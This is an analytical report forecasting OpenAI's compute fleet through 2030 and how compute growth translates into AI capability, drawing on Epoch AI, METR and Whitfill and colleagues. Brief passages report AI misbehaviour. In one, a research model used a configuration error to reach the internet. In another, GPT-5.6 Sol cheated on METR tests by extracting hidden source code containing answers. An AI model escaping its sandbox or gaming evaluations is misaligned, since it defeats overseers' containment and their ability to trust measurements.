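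The American midterm elections of November 2026 made further delays more likely. Voters in Texas and Georgia elected governors who had called for pauses in data centre development, according to Gil's *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout*. The morning after the vote, OpenAI's leaders discussed whether they had to reset expectations for the company's 2027 capacity, according to an unnamed source in Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America’s AI Boom*. The same article cites an estimate by the investment bank Evercore ISI that Texas, Georgia and Ohio have more than 40% of planned US data centre capacity. Goldman Sachs estimated that about 45% is in states that may introduce new limits, with a quarter in Texas alone, according to Veja's *A ressaca eleitoral que ameaça os planos bilionários da OpenAI*.

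These shares cover capacity that new rules could affect, but most of it may still get built. Brad Gerstner, who invests in AI companies, guessed that 25–35% of the US construction planned for 2027 was at risk. But projects with approval will mostly continue, and the winning candidates had given few details. OpenAI's exposure after 2027 is larger. If its Ohio and Georgia campuses grow evenly, they will supply about 6 GW by the end of 2030, a fifth of the target. Most of its other announced sites are in Texas. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) reports that the company offered commitments to Georgia residents in July, months before the vote.

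A lack of money is unlikely to halt compute growth before 2028. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that the company expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, so it can probably pay that year's bills without new investors. But in early 2026 it expected to burn $85 billion in 2028, which could use up most of what remained.

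The warning signs would appear in 2027, when OpenAI has to sign contracts for much of its 2029 capacity. One has already appeared. OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed flat at about $50 billion in October and November, nearly 20% below its own outlook for the quarter. Veja reports that OpenAI first hoped to raise at least $30 billion in the funding round it later cut to $20 billion.

OpenAI could also choose to slow down. On election night Altman wrote that keeping people in control of the future "should ultimately constrain AI progress". He did not specify a limit on capacity, and three days later OpenAI's finance chief said the expansion would continue.

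On this evidence, a delay is the most likely of the five scenarios. Meeting every milestone would require OpenAI's sites to do better than the comparable ones tracked so far, and a full halt would require OpenAI to stop signing contracts while it still has money and says it has too little compute.

### What the training pauses changed

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 for security reasons, but there is no public sign that the pauses lowered projections of its fleet. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*, reported the first pause on 18 August, a day after OpenAI's lease of the large Ohio campus became public.

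The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It lasted 11 days, and OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference with its most capable models on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the same date. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to search for weaknesses during the pause, so even some of the affected research compute was in use.

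New orders followed. ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* reports that in November OpenAI signed a six-year agreement for 457 MW from the cloud company TensorWave, with the first chips due in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. This agreement is better evidence than the Ohio lease, which OpenAI must have negotiated before the first pause. OpenAI's leaders discussed lowering their expectations for 2027 because of the elections.

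In a projection, the pauses therefore reduce utilisation but leave capacity unchanged. Eleven days is 3% of a year, so if all of OpenAI's research had stopped, and research used half the fleet, the loss would have been about 1.5% of the year's compute. The real loss was probably smaller because the pause covered only the most capable models.

Much longer pauses could eventually reduce orders. If OpenAI stopped frontier training for six months, it would still owe rent on its chips. It could use them to serve customers or perhaps rent them out, but it would have less reason to order more. Because of the lead time, its capacity would show the effect one or two years later, so steady capacity right after a long pause would not be evidence that orders had continued.

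### Testing one assumption at a time

The table shows a one-at-a-time sensitivity test for OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2030, changing a single input each time and leaving the others at their baseline values. Like the scenarios, it is illustrative arithmetic.

| Assumption changed | Fleet in 2030 (million H100e) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None (30 GW, H100e per GW rising 1.34x a year) | 115 | |
| H100e per GW rises 1.2x a year | 67 | −42% |
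| H100e per GW rises 1.5x a year | 204 | +77% |
| One-year delay after 2027 | 90 | −21% |
| 70% delivery | 80 | −30% |
| OpenAI's gigawatts are facility power | 80 | −30% |
| Target raised to 40 GW | 153 | +33% |
| 30 GW due at the start of 2030, then 9 GW more that year | 149 | +30% |
| 10 or 15 GW at the end of 2027 instead of 12 | 115 | none |

The estimated effect of a delay depends slightly on the shape of the growth curve. If growth is constant between the milestones, a one-year delay leaves OpenAI with 22.1 GW and about 85 million H100e.

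Apart from a complete halt, the yearly gain in chips per gigawatt matters most, because even small differences in the rate compound over five years. The 1.34x figure also comes from only two yearly changes, calculated from rounded numbers. Epoch AI's September medians imply a gain of 1.43x in 2025 alone. At that rate, the 2030 fleet would be about 160 million chips.

An ageing fleet lowers the estimate, because most chips will be more than a year old once capacity grows by only 1.3x a year. The capacity OpenAI added in 2025 had about 1 million H100e per GW. If that figure rises 1.34x a year for each year's new capacity and OpenAI keeps all its old chips, it would have about 78 million H100e in 2030 on the smooth path, a third less than the baseline. If it replaced chips after four years, it would have about 94 million.

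New chips may improve faster than that. Epoch AI's projection for the New Mexico site assumes 2.9 million H100e per GW at the end of 2028, which implies a gain of about 1.43x a year for new capacity. With chips replaced every four years, the fleet would then reach roughly 120 million H100e. The baseline of 115 million is therefore possible, but only with both fast improvement and regular replacement. If either is missing, 80 to 100 million is more realistic, even if all 30 GW are delivered.

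### Why the 2027 milestone still matters

Changing the 2027 milestone doesn't affect the 2030 fleet, because the paths meet again at 30 GW, but it does change how much computing OpenAI can do before then. A fleet of 1 million H100e running for a year provides 1 million H100e-years. The table shows the totals, assuming capacity grows in a straight line between milestones.

| Capacity at the end of 2027 | Million H100e-years, 2026–27 | Million H100e-years, 2026–30 |
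|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | 16 | 184 |
| 12 GW | 19 | 193 |
| 15 GW | 23 | 207 |

The lowest and highest values differ by about 40% for the first two years but by only 12% for all five, since most of the computing happens in 2029 and 2030. Getting this milestone right is therefore important for forecasting the models of 2027 or 2028 but makes little difference for those of 2031.

### Combining the uncertainties

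Testing assumptions one at a time doesn't give the probability of any particular fleet size. Forecasters use simulation for that, as Epoch AI did for OpenAI's past capacity. An older Epoch AI model uses simulation to estimate when developers could afford to train AI that would transform the economy. Each run draws values for growth in spending, chip improvement, algorithmic progress and the computing required, then calculates a path year by year. The probability that developers could afford the training by a given date is the share of runs in which they can afford it by then.

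In each run, a simulation of OpenAI's fleet would have to:

1. Draw a meaning for each vague statement, such as 10 to 15 GW for "low double-digit" and IT or facility power for the gigawatts.
2. Draw a delay for each site and the share of sites that nobody finishes.
3. Draw the yearly improvement in chips and the age at which OpenAI replaces them.

The hard part of the simulation is sampling the delays. A simple simulation treats each site's delay as independent, so good luck at some sites largely cancels out bad luck at others. If the capacity for 2028 to 2030 is spread over ten equal sites, each with a 30% chance of opening a year late, the chance that six or more are late is only about 5%.

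Now suppose the sites share some risks. In one future out of five, credit is tight or states restrict construction, and each site has an 80% chance of being late. In the other four, each site's chance is 17.5%. The average is still three late sites out of ten, but the chance of six or more rises to about 20%. A simulation that left out the shared risks would get the average right but badly underestimate the chance of a large shortfall.

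OpenAI's sites share risks. After Oracle's notice about New Mexico, the delay came up in financing talks for other projects, including SB Energy's Ohio campus for OpenAI. SB Energy postponed its stock market listing that week. The elections raised the risk of slower permits and lowered the share prices of companies that have to pay for the buildings.

Finance and chip supply are linked as well. 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* that Oracle has contracts to supply OpenAI with 6 GW, most of it still in development. Oracle spent $23.7 billion more than it took in during one quarter and plans to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders. If those investors hesitate, OpenAI could lose both buildings and chips, even if it has enough money itself.

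But some errors partly cancel out. 鲍 and 张 also quote Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that supply meets only about 70% of demand. When other buyers postpone their data centres, more chips become available to OpenAI. According to Fakti.bg, Altman has warned that several chipmakers are counting on orders from the same few customers. A slowdown at one developer could therefore leave the others with cheaper compute. A forecaster simulating several developers should model a credit squeeze as hurting all of them, but a setback at one as helping the rest.

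The simplest way to include these links is to start each run by drawing the shared conditions: the credit market, state policies and chip supply. Site delays, cancellations and replacement rates then depend on those draws.

### Why a narrow range can mislead

Running a simulation thousands of times removes the random noise of drawing values but not any error in the assumed ranges, so the results can look more precise than they are. In Epoch AI's older model, several of those ranges came from internal polls. In October 2023 Epoch AI replaced its range for growth in training investment, previously 34% to 91% a year, because it had decided to use the trend for all significant training runs instead of only the largest. Two months earlier it had fixed a bug that produced absurdly low computing requirements in a few simulation runs. Epoch AI warned that the output did not represent its overall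 view of when such AI would arrive.

Leaving out a scenario can matter more than the width of any range. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that OpenAI will have between 21 and 40 GW in 2030, and 90% sure that H100e per GW will grow by 1.2x to 1.5x a year. If the two are independent, the 90% range for the fleet is about 60 to 215 million H100e. Giving the halt scenario a 10% chance lowers the bottom of that range to about 33 million and barely changes the top. The 10% is a judgement that can't be derived from data on past growth.

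A forecaster should publish the scenarios and the probability assigned to each beside any simulated range, so that readers who disagree about the chance of a halt can adjust the result themselves.

### Which missing facts matter most

The most valuable missing information is which chips OpenAI will install, when they will arrive and how long it will keep them. At plausible rates of chip improvement, the same 30 GW could supply anywhere from 67 to 204 million H100e. Some contracts disclose part of this information, such as the TensorWave agreement, which specifies the chip (AMD's Instinct MI455X), the power and the delivery dates. Similar details for OpenAI's contracts with Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft would narrow the range more than anything else, at least through the end of 2028. Most chips for 2030 are still being designed, so some uncertainty will remain whatever OpenAI discloses.

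The second most useful evidence would be a list of sites with their contracted capacity, power connection dates and cancellation terms. This would help distinguish between the delay, 70% delivery and original plan scenarios, which range from 80 to 115 million H100e. It would also show how easily OpenAI could stop expanding, and therefore how much weight to give the much lower halt scenario. If OpenAI publishes an S-1, it may contain the cancellation terms. County permits and satellite images can supply some of the dates.

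The exact deadline for the 30 GW matters next most. If OpenAI means the start of 2030 and keeps building at the same pace, its fleet at the end of that year will be about 30% larger than in the baseline. Whether the gigawatts measure IT or facility power makes an equally large difference, but learning the answer would probably change the projection less, because Epoch AI already puts a 90% chance on OpenAI's past figures meaning IT power.

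A precise figure for the end of 2027 matters least for projecting the 2030 fleet, because it doesn't change the result. But it will be the first of these facts that outsiders can check, and a large shortfall would be strong evidence for the delay or 70% delivery scenario three years before the final deadline.

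## From projected compute to projected capability

To forecast capability from a developer's compute fleet, a forecaster has to estimate what share of the fleet is used for research and how much the models improve with more research compute. Neither has stayed constant, so a fourfold increase in the fleet over a year can accompany quite different amounts of progress.

### From the fleet to the largest training run

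Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 compute is the most detailed for any frontier developer. According to press reports based on investor documents, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference that year. Its accounts also included $1 billion for research compute, a cost OpenAI spread over several years. Assuming two years, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024, which brings the total with training to $5 billion.

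Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced over roughly the same period. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The final runs together cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion and 7% of OpenAI's whole compute bill, and most of the compute went to experiments.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of spending on research compute at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Final runs probably made up a larger share of the operations performed, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

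The word "training" in company accounts is therefore misleading. OpenAI's $3 billion in training spending was about six times the estimated cost of its final training runs. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each took roughly a third of AI power, presumably using "training" in the same broad sense.

OpenAI's research share has since fallen from 74% of its compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025, though some evidence suggests the 2025 share was higher. In a study of AI companies' profits, Epoch AI used 40% as inference's share of OpenAI's compute, which leaves 60% for research. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* cites leaked accounts in which OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue. If all of that money went to compute, the research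 share was 64%.

On any of these figures, OpenAI's spending on compute to serve users grew faster than its spending on research compute. Research compute spending rose from $5 billion to between $8 billion and $10.6 billion, an increase to 1.6x to 2.1x the earlier level, while total compute spending rose to about 2.4x. TechSpot reports the same pattern in the full accounts, where cost of revenue grew 2.8x and research and development grew 2.5x, although both categories include more than compute.

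Anthropic's compute spending, by contrast, shifted toward training, research and internal use. Tom's Hardware estimates that spending on these rose from at least $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.93 billion a year later. It grew by a factor of about 4.9, while total compute spending grew by a factor of 3.8. A forecaster who assumed that research compute grew as fast as total compute would have overestimated OpenAI's research compute and underestimated Anthropic's.

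The size of a single run is also unknown. Suppose a developer's fleet quadruples while its research share falls from 74% to 50%, so research compute grows 2.7x. If final runs go from 10% to 20% of research compute, the compute they use grows 5.4x. If they fall to 5%, it grows only 1.35x.

Epoch AI and EPRI avoided this problem by forecasting the largest run from the history of individual runs:

Growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (gain in energy efficiency × growth in run duration).

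Epoch AI and EPRI expected training compute to keep growing 4–5x a year and the energy efficiency of leading chips to keep improving 1.4x a year. Developers had been lengthening their training runs by 26–50% a year, but many runs already lasted more than 100 days, and a developer that trains for much longer risks releasing an outdated model. Epoch AI and EPRI therefore expected durations to grow only 10–20% a year. They concluded that the power needed for the largest run would grow 2.2x to 2.9x a year and reach 4 to 16 GW in 2030.

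OpenAI's fleet would average about 27 GW that year on the smooth path through its milestones. A four-month run at 4 GW would use 5% of the year's compute. Final runs would get about that much if half the fleet's compute went to research and a tenth of that went to final runs. A run at 16 GW would use 20% of the year's compute, or two fifths of research compute. The low end of the forecast therefore fits how OpenAI has divided its compute, while the high end would require it to spend a far smaller share of its research compute on experiments. A 16 GW run might also need several sites, and Google DeepMind has already trained some of its models across more than one.

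### From research compute to time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of software tasks a model can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's research compute grew at a roughly constant rate. Whitfill and colleagues modeled the relationship between the two to estimate how a slowdown in compute growth would affect the horizon.

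Their capability equation is

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*).

Here *Y* is the 50% time horizon and *C* is training compute. *A* measures how efficiently algorithms use that compute, so doubling *A* has the same effect as doubling *C*. *F* can be any smooth function.

Their research equation, a standard one in the economics of ideas, describes how algorithms improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*.

*E* is the compute used for experiments. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*. More experiments speed up progress, but each advance makes the next one harder to find. *A* can grow at a constant rate only if these effects balance, which happens when

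Growth rate of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth rate of *E*.

While compute grows as fast as it has recently, *A* gets close to this rate within months. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of research compute, the equations combine into

Growth rate of *Y* = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth rate of research compute.

The factor *γ* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when *A* × *C* rises by 1%. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving a growth rate means going from 4x a year to 2x, not to 2.5x. If *γ* is constant, halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

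Whitfill and colleagues estimate *γ* at about 0.454 and quote 0.95 for *λ*/*β*, which together give a multiplier of 0.89. With that multiplier, a seven-month doubling time corresponds to compute growth of about 3.8x a year, close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth of OpenAI's fleet in 2024 and 2025.

The argument depends on the assumption that experimental compute, rather than the number or ability of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues consider this assumption plausible but contestable. The assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without needing more hardware.

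### The test on Llama and Qwen models

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether *γ* is constant by comparing models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family were trained with the same methods, so *A* is fixed, and if *γ* is constant, a graph of log time horizon against log training compute should be a straight line. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the other models' horizons from benchmark scores.

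Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to 30 data points, allowing each family to start from a different level on each benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for those starting levels (R² = 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 size on the same text and the biggest had too little data for its size. After they adjusted training compute for this, R² rose to 0.949.

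The line fits well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but two model families are a small sample, and the paper does not treat the result as decisive. The test also covers only the capability equation. Because algorithms don't change within a family, the test can't show whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. At the paper's values, that untested link accounts for nearly half of the predicted effect of compute growth.

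The model also estimates algorithmic progress at about 3.5x a year. That agrees with earlier research, but the 95% interval runs from about 2x to 37x, so the agreement is only weak support for the estimate.

### How long the projected delays are

Whitfill and colleagues based their projection of future compute on OpenAI's September 2025 forecast of its yearly spending, in which growth slows sharply after 2027. They assumed that growth would stay at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and compared the results with a continuation of the old trend.

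| Time horizon | Success rate | Delay from the compute slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 50% | 2 years |
| One week, with diminishing returns | 50% | 7 years |
| One month | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month | 80% | 7 years |

Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth has slowed. Requiring 80% reliability also lengthens the delay, since a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon and must grow more to reach a given length.

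The row with diminishing returns uses a curve in which *γ* falls as compute grows. This curve fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better (R² of 0.972), but Whitfill and colleagues also had to assume that training takes a tenth of research compute. The jump from two years to seven shows that the delays are very sensitive to curvature that is barely visible in the 30 data points.

### The formula applied to OpenAI's later plans

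The figures below are illustrative arithmetic, not results from the paper. They use the growth of OpenAI's fleet in place of the growth of its research compute. The formula becomes

New doubling time = old doubling time × ln(old compute growth factor) ÷ ln(new compute growth factor).

OpenAI's fleet grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025. After 2027, the company's milestones imply growth of 1.82x a year (1.36x in power times 1.34x in chips per gigawatt). Doubling times therefore become 2.3 times as long (ln 4 / ln 1.82). The table also shows what happens if research's share of the fleet changes between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030.

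| Research share of the fleet | Research compute growth | Doubling time, if 7 months before | Doubling time, if 4 months before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.82x | 16 months | 9 months |
| Falls from 50% to 40% | 1.69x | 19 months | 11 months |
| Rises from 50% to 65% | 1.99x | 14 months | 8 months |

A change in the share of compute used for research affects the projection less than the choice of starting trend does. Inference could take a larger share if revenue grows quickly, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, or a smaller share if OpenAI follows Anthropic.

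OpenAI's current plans imply a milder slowdown in compute growth than the one Whitfill and colleagues used. In OpenAI's September 2025 forecasts, total spending grew only about 6% in 2030. With a 30% yearly gain in compute per dollar, compute would grow about 1.4x that year, which would stretch a seven-month doubling time to 30 months. On the front-loaded path to OpenAI's later total of $856 billion, spending grows 26% in 2030, and the doubling time is about 20 months. The paper's method still works with the new numbers, but its published delays are too long for OpenAI's current plans.

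### Faster growth since 2024

Time horizons have also grown faster than the seven-month trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1, but every 3.4 months between o1 and Opus 4.6.

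The acceleration in time-horizon growth is probably real, although its size is uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee warns that the acceleration could be a statistical artefact. But even a 5-hour horizon would mean a doubling time of 4.8 months since o1, and ending the series at GPT-5 gives 3.7 months.

Compute growth doesn't explain the shorter doubling time. If compute growth of 4x a year corresponds to a seven-month doubling time, a four-month doubling time would require growth of about 11x a year. OpenAI's fleet grew 4x, and the company used a shrinking share of it for research.

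A one-off improvement in training methods could explain the faster horizon growth and leave the model mostly intact. o1 was OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. If developers are still benefiting from that change, horizon growth should eventually fall back towards the pace that compute growth supports.

The faster trend changes which milestones a slowdown would delay. A one-month horizon (about 167 working hours) is 3.8 doublings above the 12-hour horizon of February 2026. With a doubling every four months, models would reach it around May 2027, before OpenAI's compute growth is due to slow. The four-year delay that Whitfill and colleagues project for this milestone would disappear. The slowdown would instead affect the step from one month to one year, which would take about 33 months if the horizon doubled every nine months, compared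 with 14 months if it doubled every four.

### AI systems that speed up research

Developers now use AI for much of their own research, which Whitfill and colleagues' main model leaves out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct test so far of whether progress can accelerate without faster compute growth. For 11 weeks, METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers to investigate how much difference using AI for research makes there.

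METR compared Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

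METR's statement covers only training compute, but Anthropic would have had to expand its experiments implausibly fast for the compute-only model to explain the speedup. If the index rises in step with the logarithm of the time horizon and training compute keeps growing 4x a year, then at the paper's values, growth in experimental compute would have to rise from 4x a year to about 50x for progress to become 1.9 times as fast. Even at the bottom of METR's interval, it would have to rise to about 17x. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew 4.9x.

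There are better reasons to doubt the finding. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR also acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos instead of lasting acceleration. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x and made that reading much harder to defend. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

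Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers vary widely. Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considers this very weak evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that when the company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. If that valuation is accurate, the agents are worth the same as a 1.4x increase in compute, or about three months of growth at 4x a year.

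A test METR published in July 2026 gave less encouraging results. It asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, with up to $10,000 to spend per attempt. People needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1%. Stronger models have appeared since, but the task had an exact score, and AI should do comparatively well on such tasks.

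### Could AI labour offset slower compute growth?

Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the research equation in an appendix. They use an estimate that labour accounts for about two thirds of OpenAI's research input and compute for the rest, with staff growing 1.6x a year. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because human staff grows slowly, whereas AI labour can grow much faster, so the result doesn't show that labour hardly matters.

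By the same equation, if compute growth falls from 4x to 1.82x a year, the combined research labour of people and AI would have to grow about 8x a year to keep horizons on their earlier trend. This figure is illustrative and may be too low, because the equation lets labour replace experiments without limit. AI systems doing research also run on the same chips as the experiments. A single large jump in AI labour would speed up research for a while, but the effect would fade as ideas became harder to find, so Anthropic's recent acceleration could still be temporary.

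In the AI Futures Model, from the AI 2027 forecasters, better AI contributes labour to research, which produces better AI. Progress in the model still depends heavily on compute. In simulations with a modified version, a developer whose research compute fell to a tenth and stayed there progressed about six times more slowly than one whose research compute stopped growing (80% interval 3.5 to 8 times).

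A tenfold cut in compute slows progress by less than tenfold because software keeps improving. Progress at first falls tenfold, since the developer does a tenth as much training. The developer also runs fewer experiments, but software improvement falls less than tenfold, and each improvement makes later training more effective, so progress partly recovers. If software research has very low returns, the full tenfold slowdown remains. The slowdown also depends somewhat on timing, and falls to about fivefold if the cut comes two years before AI can fully automate coding.

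The two models' predictions differ most when compute growth halts. In Whitfill and colleagues' equations, algorithms would still improve after a halt, but more and more slowly, and the growth rate of the time horizon would approach zero. In the AI Futures Model, a developer with a fixed fleet can still reach much higher capability because its AI systems take over more of the research. A forecaster who uses the halt scenario for OpenAI should therefore run it through both models.

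### What the newest measurements favour

METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough for the best models. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended on how it treated the model's frequent cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* puts the possible horizons at 11.3 hours to over 270 hours. METR had earlier estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, but only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long. Neither result can show whether growth has slowed or accelerated since February.

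In November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR's researchers did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this is evidence against very strong feedback from AI labour in the near future.

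OpenAI's data on its own research tasks show much shorter horizons than METR's. In October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which puts their 50% horizon at no more than a few hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for inference systems.

However, those agents improved quickly. In March they completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. At those success rates, their horizon more than doubled in seven months, assuming the mix of tasks stayed similar. Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue the opposite in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, because the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. Both findings can be right, because agents can succeed more often at long tasks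 without becoming dependable on short ones. The 80% horizon matters more for a developer that wants to hand over research without checking every result.

The evidence from 2024 to 2026 counts against a model in which only compute growth determines the pace of progress. At Anthropic, AI labour is the most likely reason that progress has differed from what compute growth alone would predict. But frontier developers' compute has grown rapidly throughout this period, so nobody has yet observed how a slowdown in compute growth affects progress. Compute also has a large role in the AI Futures Model, so progress would be unlikely to continue at its recent pace if compute growth fell by more than half.

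For 2028 to 2030, a nine-month doubling time is a reasonable central assumption because it combines the recent pace with the slowdown in OpenAI's plans. Sixteen months is the better estimate if the gains since 2024 came mostly from a one-off change in training methods. A four-month doubling time would require AI to take over much of the research judgement it still lacked in METR's November tests.
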